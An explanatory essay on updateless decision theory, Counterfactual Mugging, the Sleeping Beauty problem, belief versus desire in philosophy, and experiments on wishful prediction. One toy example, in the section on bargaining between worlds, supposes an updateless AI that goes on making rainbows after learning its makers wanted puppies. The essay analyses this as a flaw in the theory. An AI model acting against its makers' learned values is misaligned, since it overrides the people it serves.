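Matolcsi begins with a man who says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. Matolcsi is sure the man is wrong, but nobody could tell him so if probabilities were as personal as tastes in ice cream. But a formal prior does not supply a standard that would show his error. The universal distribution depends on the choice of programming language and assumes that a computer program could produce everything we observe. It may also imply that people who seem to be making important decisions are probably in a simulation.

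Betting odds are the other obvious way to define a probability. Your probability for an event is 10% if you are indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.10. Money is a poor prize because ten dollars is not worth much during hyperinflation. Chocolate works better, but your answers then depend on how you value repeated experiences that you forget. Matolcsi's best candidate for the prize is a happy planet that comes into existence so far away that nothing on Earth affects it.

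Savage had to assume that each prize was equally good in every state, and the distant planet is a prize chosen to make that assumption true. The planet meets the assumption for questions about rain or hyperinflation, but not for the question of whether we are in a simulation, because we would have to specify whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation. The assumption may also fail for the number of alien civilisations, since one more happy planet might matter less in a universe that already has plenty. Matolcsi keeps probabilities for everyday matters but, for questions like the last two, asks which bet or action is at stake.

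This advice fits an updateless agent well. If one copy of the agent is in a simulation and another is not, and both receive the same input, its policy gives the same output in both places. The agent never has to estimate how likely it is to be the simulated copy. But it must know how much a gain inside the simulation counts against a loss outside, so Matolcsi's approach still needs weights even though it avoids the word "probability".

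### Why not care only about the good worlds?

A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why anyone should care about worlds where things go badly if the weights are up to us. The woman with the umbrella could decide to care only about the two dry worlds. Never taking an umbrella would then score 10, the highest utility in her table, and she would have no reason to look at the sky. Under her original weights, this policy scores 7, while the best one scores 7.8.

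Dai replied that people don't adopt such a prior because they already have a different one. They care about other worlds too, and want to make those better. Switching to the cheerful weights would make things worse as judged by the weights the woman has now. Dai compared adopting such a prior to changing your utility function so that every outcome is infinitely good, which people don't do either.

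The commenter still saw no reason to work on the difficult worlds, since there are infinitely many in which he gets what he wants anyway. He added that peculiar strategies also succeed in infinitely many worlds, such as those that reward people for covering their skin in red paint. Dai asked whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if he heard a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If he would carry on much as before, Dai argued, he already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter said this was a good point and that he would have to think about it.

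He also answered from experience. When he was younger he had tried wishing for things and it hadn't worked, which was evidence that he does not live in any world where wishing works. His memories suggested to him that his experience would keep following a simple world, which he thought was close to saying that only one such world is real.

His memories alone cannot show this, because for every world in which wishes always fail, there is another in which they have failed up to today and start working tomorrow. His memories are the same in both. To expect failure tomorrow, he has to give the first world more weight, and the question was what that weight means. Someone who believes in a single real world has the same difficulty, so the commenter's answer does not count against the caring measure in particular.

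It does point to something the caring measure has trouble describing, which is that he expects his wishes to fail. Matolcsi treats expecting an event as spending time on its consequences, and surprise as finding yourself in a situation you did not plan for. This covers what expectation does for a decision-maker. But suppose the woman cares only about dry worlds and is now standing in the rain without an umbrella. By her own measure nothing has gone wrong, because nothing that happens in this world counts. It is hard to imagine anyone in her position seeing it that way. People tend to care about themselves in whichever world they turn out to be in, which is a good reason to doubt that fixed weights describe human concern.

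Dai's reply answers the commenter's challenge, because someone with ordinary weights has no reason to exchange them for wishful ones. But it doesn't answer a person who had wishful weights from the start. Dai could tell her only that he cares about different worlds than she does. If that seems too weak a reply to the man who expects Bigfoot, then part of what we mean by probability is a standard that people can fail to meet, and a caring measure doesn't include such a standard.

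### Paying every week for one digit of pi

Evidence cannot show that the fixed weights are wrong if they are values, but if they are beliefs, an agent that never revises them seems unable to learn. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests both possibilities with a repeated version of Counterfactual Mugging.

Omega asks for $100 and the agent pays. Omega then asks again every week, forever, on the basis of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have brought $10,000 in each week for which it predicted a payment. By the agent's original weights, paying gains ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 a week on average. This figure is the same every week, so the agent always pays, and after ten years it has handed over about $52,000.

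The post then replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Dai's original algorithm would stop paying once it worked out the digit, but an agent that is also updateless about mathematics would keep paying for the sake of a case it can prove impossible.

Readers disagreed about how much the repetition adds. One saw nothing wrong with paying forever. Another said the repeated case was no different from meeting Omega once and agreeing to pay regularly, which is true if a dollar is always worth the same to the agent. A third would keep paying for the coin but never for the digit, because a world with a different digit would conflict with other things he knows. The post's author conceded in the comments that the example mostly persuades people who already agree, and recommended a second example.

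In that example, the agent's prior includes a Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. Suppose the agent gives Lizard World a weight of 1% and Earth 99%, and that Omega makes its offer once on Earth. A policy of paying gains 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900, while a policy of refusing gains 1% of the lizards' reward. If the reward is more than $490,050, the agent refuses, and it will keep refusing no matter how much evidence it collects that it lives on Earth.

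An ordinary agent could also start with an odd prior. One commenter gave the example of a God who rewards people after death for not eating apples. The reply was that an agent that conditions can at least reduce the weight of such a hypothesis if it predicts the agent's observations badly. An updateless agent's observations of Earth never reduce the weight of Lizard World. Another commenter expected worlds that reward refusal and worlds that punish it to cancel out. The author agreed that they might partly cancel, but thought that a prior not designed with this problem in mind would still often lead the agent to choose badly.

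How we judge the agent's behaviour in Lizard World depends on whether the 1% is a degree of caring or a belief. If it is a degree of caring, the agent gives up money on Earth to benefit a world it cares about slightly, much as someone might give to a distant charity. If it is a belief, the agent is acting on a guess that it has overwhelming reason to abandon. Most people would want to know where the 1% came from. If the agent's designers chose a broad prior just so that it could learn about many kinds of world, the 1% doesn't reflect anyone's decision to care about lizards.

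### Changing the prior

One remedy is to let the agent update after a delay. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a condition called Eventual Learning, under which the agent always chooses its policy using the prior conditioned on its observations up to some earlier date, which keeps moving forward. If the delay is ten years, the agent pays Omega for ten years and then stops. An observation is first an input to the policy and later changes the weights, so the weights behave like beliefs but change more slowly. The post does not present this condition as a requirement of rationality. Its imaginary critic objects that an agent that knows it will update later has a reason to rewrite itself now so that it never does. The reply is that nobody has proved that a UDT agent would leave its own decision theory unchanged either.

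Open-minded updatelessness changes the prior for different reasons. One of the people who first proposed it wrote in a comment that the agent may become aware of possibilities it had never considered, or may rethink the principles for choosing a prior.

Suppose an agent that plans to pay Omega realises that "Omega" might be a swindler who always claims the coin landed heads and never pays out. The agent gives the honest game a weight of g and the swindle 1 − g, as it would have done if it had thought of the swindle at the start. Paying gains 4,950 on average in the honest game and loses 100 in the swindle, so the agent pays if g is more than about 2%. It has changed its prior without conditioning on heads, so the tails world keeps its share of g. The agent had given the swindle no weight because it had not thought of it. This was an oversight, not a belief that swindles never happen or a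 lack of concern about them.

The argument for changing one's principles begins with an AI whose designers want it to use the human prior but have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. The AI will be able to work out which is right, and its designers would want it to do so and then drop the other. But if it treats the candidates as two possible worlds with a weight of one half each and is updateless about them, it may go on making large sacrifices for the wrong one. The post argues that people are in the same position, because they do not know exactly what their own prior is, or which prior they would endorse on reflection.

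On this account, the weights can be mistaken if the agent would not endorse them after thinking it over, although no observation of a coin or a digit shows the mistake. People revise their moral views in the same way, so the fact that the weights can be corrected does not by itself make them beliefs. One commenter, who was unsure whether priors are subjective, said that working out what priors should be is part of philosophy.

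### Separating worlds by what the agent might value

The post also suggests treating a policy as a bargain between worlds. Suppose the agent has $500, Omega will come five times, and the agent chooses how often to pay to maximise the product of its final wealth in the two worlds.

| Payments | Wealth where Omega rewards it | Wealth where it pays | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
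| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

It pays twice and then stops, which many people will find more sensible than paying every time or never. But the example is weaker evidence for bargaining than it looks. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so an ordinary updateless agent with weights of one half would also pay twice if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth. Its weights would stay the same, but each $100 loss would matter more to it as it became poorer. The post presents the example only as a toy analysis and leaves the general theory as an open problem.

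Bargaining is more useful when an agent is unsure what it ought to value. In a comment, the post's author considers an AI that does not know whether its makers value puppies or rainbows and gives each possibility a weight of one half. Filling its universe with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Before acting, the AI will see evidence that settles which they value.

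| Policy | Each set of values covers only the world where it is correct | Each set of values covers both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever the evidence supports | 95 | 95 |

In the first column, the updateless AI learns what to value because its best policy is to follow the evidence. In the second, rainbows made in the world where puppies are what matters also count under the rainbow values. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if the rainbow values are correct and nothing otherwise, for an average of 100. The AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that its makers wanted puppies.

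Demski's Geometric UDT deals with such cases by dividing the possible worlds into groups, according to what the agent might turn out to care about. The agent must choose a policy that is Pareto-optimal between the groups, meaning that no other policy is better for one group without being worse for another. All three policies in the second column pass this test. If the agent also multiplies the groups' results, as in the bargain with Omega, following the evidence scores 90 × 100 = 9,000, while each of the others scores zero because it leaves one group with nothing. (Doing the opposite of what the evidence supports also scores 9,000, unless each set of values counts its own world at least slightly more.)

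If all the worlds are in one group, the theory is ordinary UDT and the agent pays in Counterfactual Mugging. If heads and tails are in different groups, the agent may refuse, since paying makes the heads group worse off. The agent would then be treating the coin's result as partly determining what it cares about, because it wants good outcomes in whichever world is real. If every fact bears on what the agent values, it can behave just like an agent that conditions. Its decisions at different times still have a common purpose, because they all concern the same question about what matters, even if its opinion about the answer changes.

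Demski does not regard the details as settled, but the idea puts the line between belief and value in an unusual place. In the umbrella example, the line separated a world's weight from the utility of what happens there. Here it separates the facts the agent is updateless about from the facts it allows to change what it is trying to achieve, and someone has to decide which facts belong in each group.

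### What an agent gives up by learning

Martín Soto, whom *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* thanks for discussions, has argued that updatelessness trades off against learning. A comment under the post makes the case that an agent cannot get the full benefits of both. If the agent updates on a fact, it loses whatever it could have gained by ignoring that fact, as an ordinary agent does with Omega. If it never updates on the fact, a bad prior can mislead it forever.

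The commenter doubted that any general rule could distinguish safe updates from harmful ones in advance. Open-minded updatelessness seems to provide such a rule, which is to update on what your prior really is but not on how coins land. But your prior is also a fact about the world, and some Omega could reward agents for not updating on it.

The post's author replied that an agent could pay Omega a limited number of times, or some fraction of the time, and get part of both benefits. The commenter answered that this only divides the decisions into two groups, and that the agent still has to choose in each one. Both descriptions are accurate, because the author is describing a long series of similar decisions, where a mixture may do better than either extreme, and the commenter is describing each decision in the series.

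The commenter suggested giving up the search for a general solution and studying the world we live in, to find out what kinds of learning tend to be safe here. He expected this to involve some almost ethical reflection about which worlds we care about and which we are willing to give up. An agent that updates on the digit of pi stops paying Omega the weekly $100 for the sake of the case in which the digit is different. It behaves the same way whether it has learned that the case is impossible or no longer cares what would happen there.

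## Sleeping Beauty and the exchange of belief for concern

The Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2000, makes it possible to calculate how large a difference in concern has the same effect as a given difference in belief. On Sunday, researchers explain their plan to Beauty and put her to sleep. They toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She cannot tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

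Halfers say the probability of heads is one half, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking tells her nothing new about the coin. Thirders say it is one third, because she could be having any of three wakings, she has no reason to favour one, and only one follows heads. Most published positions are thirder, according to *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026). If the researchers ran the experiment many times, the coin would land heads in half of the experiments, but only a third of the wakings would follow heads, so the results would not settle the matter until someone decided whether to count experiments or wakings.

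If the researchers then tell Beauty that it is Monday, a thirder who conditions on this raises her probability of heads from 1/3 to 1/2. A halfer who conditions on it raises hers from 1/2 to 2/3, which is odd, because in some versions the researchers don't toss the coin until Monday night. The philosopher David Lewis accepted this result. Other halfers, called double halfers, stay at 1/2 and give up ordinary conditioning in cases like this.

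### The price of a coupon

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks what Beauty should do rather than what she should believe. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If her utility is proportional to money, what is the most she should pay for each coupon?

Suppose she decides on Sunday whether to buy at a price of £x. Since she can't tell the wakings apart, she will do the same thing at each of them. After heads she loses x. After tails she gains 1 − x twice. If she adds up the gains from all her wakings, buying is worth

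½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should pay up to £2/3, or about 67p. If she averages the gains over the wakings in each world instead, buying is worth

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x,

and she should pay no more than 50p.

Both calculations give tails a probability of one half, and neither uses a probability that today is Monday. But someone who saw Beauty pay 66p might conclude that she thought tails was twice as likely as heads.

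Either belief can lead to either price. Let t be the probability she gives to tails when she wakes, and let k be how many times she counts a gain after tails. Buying is worthwhile if tk(1 − x) exceeds (1 − t)x, so the most she will pay is tk / (tk + 1 − t).

| Probability of tails | How she counts a gain after tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | Once, for the coupon in front of her | 67p |
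| 1/2 | Twice, for the coupons at both wakings | 67p |
| 1/2 | Once, for the coupon in front of her | 50p |
| 2/3 | Half, as her share of a joint decision | 50p |
| 2/3 | Twice, for the coupons at both wakings | 80p |

Under causal decision theory, Beauty considers only what her purchase causes, so she counts one coupon. Under evidential decision theory, she also considers what her purchase is evidence for. Buying now is strong evidence that she buys at her other waking, so she counts that coupon too. Armstrong points out that an evidential halfer therefore generally acts like a causal thirder, as in the first two rows. In the last row, Beauty counts the extra waking twice, once in her belief and once in her concern. If she pays 75p, she loses an average of 12.5p per experiment by the Sunday calculation.

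Only the product of t and k matters for a given probability of heads, much as only the product of weight and utility mattered when we rescaled a world. But k has a familiar meaning here, because it measures how much responsibility Beauty takes for a self whose experience she will not remember.

Armstrong describes his theory as the version of UDT for problems about self-location. In UDT's terms, the heads program calls S once and the tails program calls it twice with the same input. Each program has a weight of one half, and the utility function either adds or averages the gains within a program. An updateless Beauty can work out her price without deciding whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

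### Whose gains count

There are other possibilities besides adding and averaging. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a variant in which nobody exists before the coin toss. A machine creates one person after heads, or two identical people in separate rooms after tails. Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and assumes that each is equally likely to be the one created after heads.

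Suppose Beauty is selfish and identifies herself with one particular body. She doesn't care what happens in a heads world containing only Snow White, so buying is worth ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) to her, and she pays up to 67p. If she instead identifies with whoever has her psychology, she counts the only person in the heads world as herself, whichever body that person has. After tails she still cares about only one of the two people. Buying is now worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), and she pays up to 50p. Both versions of Beauty are selfish and know the same facts, but they disagree about which person would have been her.

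An agent who averages can also change her price by caring about other people. The most she will pay rises from 50p to about 57p if she includes one bystander in the average, and to about 66p if she includes 100. Halfers have a similar problem with belief, because their probabilities depend on the reference class, the set of observers they count as people they might have been. Enlarging this class moves their answers towards the thirder's. Armstrong suggests that choosing a reference class is closely analogous to choosing whom to care about.

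He applies this idea to the Doomsday argument, in which halfer reasoning seems to show that humanity will probably die out soon, because we are less unusual in living so early if few people come after us. Suppose that event X would save humanity, and that X and an unrelated event Y each have a probability of one half. If X happens, 200 billion people will ever live; otherwise, 100 billion will. Someone who cares about average welfare can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens. A pound raises the average less when there are more people, so the coupon on Y is worth one and a half times as much to her. She would appear to be betting on extinction, although she considers X and Y equally likely.

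Thirder reasoning has a different awkward consequence. Bostrom imagines a philosopher who is almost certain, simply because he exists, that the universe contains a trillion trillion trillion observers rather than a trillion, and who bets on it at enormous odds. Armstrong supposes that there is one such philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion in the large one. A philosopher who cares only about his own winnings bets at even odds. One who adds up all the philosophers' winnings accepts the enormous odds, because if he is right, a trillion trillion of them win.

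### What Armstrong assumes

Armstrong derives these prices from three principles, and a critic could deny any of them. One is that an agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her later self forgets the commitment or has different preferences. In the original problem, this principle is enough to derive the prices for agents who add and for agents who average. On Sunday, a causal halfer who wants to maximise her total winnings plans to buy at 60p. When she wakes, she thinks the coupon in front of her is worth 50p and turns it down, unless she keeps to her plan. Someone who thinks people should choose only by what is still possible can agree that she would benefit from binding herself, but deny that this makes buying rational if she hasn't.

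The next principle is that a problem's history does not matter if the agents, choices, probabilities and utilities are the same. It lets Armstrong extend his results to people whom a machine has just created, since they should act as if an earlier Beauty had made a plan for them. He defends the principle by imagining a drug that also erases Beauty's memories from before Monday. She would have no reason to pay to get them back before deciding about the coupon. But if keeping to a plan is reasonable only for someone who made it, the principle does not extend to newly created people, who never made one.

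The third principle is needed only for selfish agents, whose copies want different things. It requires agents to decide the same way in two situations whenever each possible joint decision gives each agent the same utility in both. Armstrong excludes joint decisions in which identical copies choose differently. A causal decision theorist would object that Beauty's choice has no effect on Snow White's, so she should not reason as if she were choosing for both. Armstrong replies that even causal decision theorists would want other people, and their own future copies, to follow this principle. That gives them a reason to promote it, but not obviously a reason to follow it when they make their own choices.

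Anthropic decision theory extends the approach to agents who are not identical. Some beliefs about how two agents' decisions are related come true if both agents hold them. "We will decide the same way" is often such a belief. An agent following the theory adopts such a belief with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. Armstrong claims only that agents who follow the theory can make gains that others miss, not that the theory is ideal. He leaves open how agents with different interests should divide those gains.

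### A chocolate she will forget

Money is easy to add up across wakings, but experiences may not be. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi has Beauty choose at each waking between a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and a piece if a random number between 0 and 1 is below p. By the betting definition, the p at which she is indifferent is her probability of heads.

If two chocolates that she forgets are worth twice as much as one, p is 1/3. But suppose that repeating an experience she has forgotten adds nothing, so that all that matters is whether she eats chocolate at least once. Choosing heads gives her that with a probability of 1/2. Choosing the random number gives it with probability p after heads. After tails she gets two independent draws, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)². She is indifferent when

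½ = ½p + ½[1 − (1 − p)²],

which simplifies to 3p − p² = 1 and makes p about 0.382. If a forgotten repetition is worth half as much as the original, p is about 0.354. Matolcsi's own view is that the repetition is worth something but less than the original, so his p would be somewhere between 0.333 and 0.382.

The coin and Beauty's evidence are the same in all these cases. Changing the random number generator can move p further. If a single draw counted for both wakings and repetition still added nothing, her chance of eating chocolate would be p after either result, and she would be indifferent at p = 1/2. It is hard to accept that her belief about a coin depends on how often somebody draws a different random number.

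### Being one of two copies

The value of Beauty's second chocolate depends on whether she gets the first, so one cannot score each waking separately. Dai raised this problem in 2009 in *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, using a game with vaccines.

Suppose someone copies you while you sleep, and both of you wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives you vaccine A if you are the original and vaccine B if you are the clone. Only one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be the one. You want at least one of you to get the vaccine that works. Both of you will press the same button, so A and B each succeed half the time, while C always succeeds.

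If we treat "I am the original" as having a probability of one half, pressing C is an even gamble between "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B". The independence axiom implies that such a gamble cannot be better than both of its results, but this one is. The axiom makes sense for gambles between worlds because only one of the results will happen. Here both happen, to different people in the same world, so the value of one can depend on the other.

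Dai considered describing the consequences either locally or globally. Local consequences, such as "I get vaccine A", have no definite utility, because you want A if your copy has B and B if your copy has A. Global consequences, such as "both of us get vaccine A", have a utility but are the same whether you are the original or the clone, so the probability of being the original doesn't affect the decision. Dai concluded that a "probability of being at a location" would have to get its meaning from its use in some broader decision theory. Without such a theory, he found it unclear what people were disagreeing about when they argued over Sleeping Beauty.

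UDT can handle the game without violating Independence between worlds. Vaccine A is effective in one world program and vaccine B in the other, and each program calls S twice with the same input. Pressing C protects somebody in both programs, while pressing A protects somebody in only one. The utility is a sum over the two programs, and the agent never has to work out which copy it is. Dai's argument therefore counts against giving every location its own probability and utility, but not against doing so for every world.

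Assigning probabilities to locations causes no problems when gains add up. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that in additive decision problems, a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises her overall expected payout, while a halfer who follows it sometimes does not. An agent who averages gains instead of adding them can reject this as evidence for one third, because she does not want the largest overall payout.

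### A credence apart from any bet

Many philosophers would reply that Elga asked what Beauty should believe, and that the answer need not depend on what she would buy. *Too clever by halving* (Button, Rothschild and Spectre, 2024) is probably the best recent defence of a single correct answer. It argues for one third without relying on bets.

A variant of the problem adds a second coin toss. After tails, the researchers wake Beauty on both days as before. After heads, the second toss decides whether they wake her only on Monday or only on Tuesday. Halfers have no reason to think the choice of day matters, so they should still say 1/2. But suppose the researchers tell her it is Monday. On Sunday she gave tails a probability of 1/2 and each version of heads 1/4. Being awake on Monday rules out only the version of heads in which she sleeps through Monday. That leaves 1/2 for tails and 1/4 for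 heads, so her probability of heads is now 1/3. If they tell her it is Tuesday, the same reasoning gives 1/3.

Button and colleagues then apply the principle that if you would give a claim the same probability whichever answer to some question you learned, you should give it that probability already. Beauty would say 1/3 on learning either day, so she should say 1/3 before learning it. The calculation for each day is ordinary conditioning, because learning the day excludes a whole possible world, so nobody has to decide how to divide probability between two wakings in the same world. A halfer has to reject the principle or explain why the second toss matters.

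They also imagine 40,000 coins, each tossed twice in this way. Beauty is awake on both days and has a screen. If a coin's first toss lands heads, its number appears on the screen on one of the two days, depending on its second toss. On any day, about 10,000 numbers appear and about 30,000 do not. Of the missing numbers, about 20,000 belong to coins whose first toss landed tails and about 10,000 to coins whose first toss landed heads. If somebody chose one coin at random beforehand and its number is missing, the chance that its first toss landed heads is about 1/3. Some halfers accept this but maintain that Beauty should say 1/2 when there is only one coin, which commits them to saying that the results of 39,999 other, independent coins are relevant to the chosen one.

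Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, defends 1/2 while granting that Beauty's evidence supports 1/3. He denies that she must believe what her evidence supports, a position he defends more generally in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025). On his view, Beauty cannot be sure of meeting the standards for an ideal reasoner, because she may lose information. She should therefore form her beliefs by the rule that, judged from Sunday, makes them as accurate as possible.

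Suppose we measure the error of a probability h for heads by its squared distance from the truth, which is (1 − h)² after heads and h² after tails. If Beauty averages the error over her wakings in each world, she expects ½(1 − h)² + ½h², which is lowest at h = 1/2. If she adds up the errors, she expects ½(1 − h)² + h², which is lowest at h = 1/3. Schwarz prefers averaging. The choice between averaging and adding also determined the price of the coupon. Here it arises without any money involved, and accuracy alone does not settle it.

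Ackermans shows that Schwarz's rule can give absurd results. Suppose that after tails the researchers wake Beauty on a million days and tell her the date on all of them except Monday and Tuesday. Her errors on those two days make up a tiny part of the average after tails, so under the rule she should be 99.9998% sure of heads whenever she wakes without knowing the date. If the average covers only wakings she can't tell apart, her credence in heads returns to 1/2. But Ackermans doubts that Beauty has any reason on Sunday to discount the accuracy of some of her future beliefs.

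*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) is a new defence of the halfer position. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) denies that there is always a correct credence. Adlam argues that when all the physical facts are fixed and you are uncertain only about which of several identical observers you are, your credences just encode your practical goals, and you are not rationally required to have any particular ones. This view fits Dai's vaccine game well, since beyond the fact that both copies exist, no physical fact makes "I am the original" true for one and false for the other. It is less convincing for Sleeping Beauty, because how the coin landed is an ordinary fact. Adlam thinks the double halfers are right about her, but the argument from the second toss applies to them too.

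If that argument succeeds, Beauty's correct credence in heads is 1/3, but how much she will pay for the coupon still depends on her values. An updateless Beauty who averages her gains could accept the argument, agree that the coin probably landed tails, and still refuse to pay 55p for a coupon that pays £1 on tails.

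## How people divide beliefs from values

Dai accepted that one can find beliefs and values in an updateless agent, but he thought people divide the two differently. The table compares these two divisions, using Nesov's reading of UDT.

| | Prior | Utility function | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts as in UDT | Value | Value | Belief |
| What people count it as | Belief | Value | Belief |
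| Does observation change it in UDT? | No | No | Yes |
| Does observation change it in people? | Yes, new probabilities replace it | No | Yes |
| Is it open to error in UDT? | Not through observation | No | Only in what someone infers from it |
| Do people think it is open to error? | Yes | Less so, or not at all | Yes |

Only the prior moves between the categories of belief and value. The woman with the umbrella would think her 30% estimate for rain was wrong if she learned that it rains on half of all days.

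The comparison assumes that people keep beliefs and values apart. Philosophers have argued about whether the two differ in kind, and psychologists have tested whether changing what people want also changes what they expect.

### Matching the world or changing it

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A diner can work out that a dish contains nuts, but this will stop her from eating it only if she also wants to avoid an allergic reaction. Hume thought desires do not represent anything, so they cannot be true or false. He allowed that we may loosely call a desire unreasonable if it depends on a false belief or leads us to choose means that won't work. Decision theorists mostly work with a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine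 what she chooses, although some dispute this.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe gave a well-known illustration of the difference. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If the shopper's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and he can't correct it by changing his list. If the detective's list says butter, the mistake is in the list, and changing the word corrects it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should match the world, as the detective's list should, while we try to make the world match our desires.

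The philosopher Michael Smith turned this into a test in 1987. If someone believes her garden is wet and then sees that it is dry, she tends to stop believing it. If she wants it to be wet, the desire remains when she sees that it is dry, and disposes her to water it.

An updateless agent's prior doesn't fit the description of a belief or a desire well. The agent keeps its weight of 0.24 on the dark, rainy world after seeing a clear sky, as it would keep a desire. But the weight doesn't dispose the agent to make that world real, which no policy could do. It only determines how much the agent's comfort in that world counts relative to its comfort in the others. It may be more like the importance someone gives to each of her friends when she can't please them all. Direction of fit is therefore a good reason to deny that the prior is a belief, but not to call it a desire.

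### Whether wanting is a kind of believing

Someone who rejects Hume's picture might say that wanting something is just believing it would be good. In the simplest version of this idea, how much you want something equals the probability you give to its being good. David Lewis argued in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and a 1996 sequel that the idea conflicts with decision theory.

Suppose a resident does not know whether her town council will build a bridge, or whether a bridge would be good for the town. She thinks all four combinations are equally likely. A reliable friend then tells her that at least one of two things is true: the council will build the bridge, or a bridge would be good.

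| Will the council build it? | Would it be good? | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Yes | No | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | No | 1/4 | 0 |

Her probability that the bridge would be good rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Jeffrey measures how much she wants the council to build it by the average utility of the worlds where it does. If a good bridge is worth 1 and a bad one 0, this average was 1/2 and remains 1/2, because her friend's remark excluded neither of the worlds with a bridge. Her belief and her desire were equal before the remark and now differ. Lewis proved that evidence can separate the two in this way for any agent whose beliefs are not trivially simple.

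Lewis's argument assumes the ordinary rule that evidence affects probability but not utility, so the friend's remark changes how likely each combination is but not how good it is. Lewis was therefore testing whether a belief about goodness could replace a desire within decision theory. Anyone who doubts the rule can reject this step of the argument.

The philosopher Huw Price replied in 1989 that one should instead compare the desire with the probability that the bridge would be good if the council builds it. This probability is 1/2 both before and after the remark, so the mismatch disappears. It equals the probability that the council builds a good bridge divided by the probability that it builds one at all. Nesov also used a ratio of two probabilities to represent preferences.

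The arithmetic in Price's reply is correct, but the reply assumes that there is a fact about which bridges are good, and that the resident's belief is about this fact. A follower of Hume would say that her opinion about which bridges are good is just a desire described as a belief. So Lewis ruled out one simple way of reducing desires to beliefs, but left others open.

### Whether wanting something makes it seem likelier

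If people keep beliefs and values apart, changing how much someone wants an outcome should not change how likely they think it is. Plenty of casual evidence suggests that it does. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. But Krizan and Windschitl (2007) point out in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* that such figures do not establish that the preference caused the prediction. What voters knew about a candidate might have influenced both, and some people may have come to support the candidate they expected to win.

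Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only experiments in which researchers varied which outcome was desirable and participants had no control over the result. Many used a card game that Marks had tried with children in 1951. The children knew what proportion of the cards had pictures, and they said whether they expected to draw one that did. When one card in ten had a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Undergraduates who played a similar game in 1953 showed a much smaller difference, with 61% expecting the marked card when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

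The combined results depended heavily on what the researchers asked.

| What participants gave | Setting | Samples | Participants | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction | Games of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| A judgment of likelihood | Games of chance | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| A judgment of likelihood | More natural settings | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

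With odds 2.26 times as high, for example, people who predict an unwanted card half the time would predict a wanted one 69% of the time. But wanting a card had almost no average effect on how likely people said it was, and about half of the individual effects were toward pessimism. One exception was an experiment in which people could win a hamburger by picking the right card out of ten, where hungry participants were more confident of picking it.

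The effect on predictions tended to be largest when the chances were even. In that case neither prediction is better supported, so people can predict the outcome they hope for without going against what they know.

Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2023), in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, looked for the same pattern outside card games. They flipped a coin to assign each of 269 students to the red or white basketball team and promised a candy bar if the student's team won. The students watched footage of a real game that stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but was one point behind. Some students predicted the winner, and others said which team was more likely to win. Both groups chose between the same two teams, so the form of the answer could not explain a difference between the groups.

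Of the students Park and colleagues asked to predict the winner, 75.4% chose their own team, compared with only 48.9% of those asked which team was more likely to win. The difference came from students on the white team, which most people thought was in the weaker position. About 74% of those asked for a prediction chose white, but only 31% of those asked which team was more likely to win did.

Strictly speaking, a question asking for a prediction and a question about likelihood should get the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that people think a request for a prediction leaves more room for a hunch. In a separate study, 101 people imagined a coworker asking about a football game and rated the prediction question as slightly more of a request for a hunch than the likelihood question.

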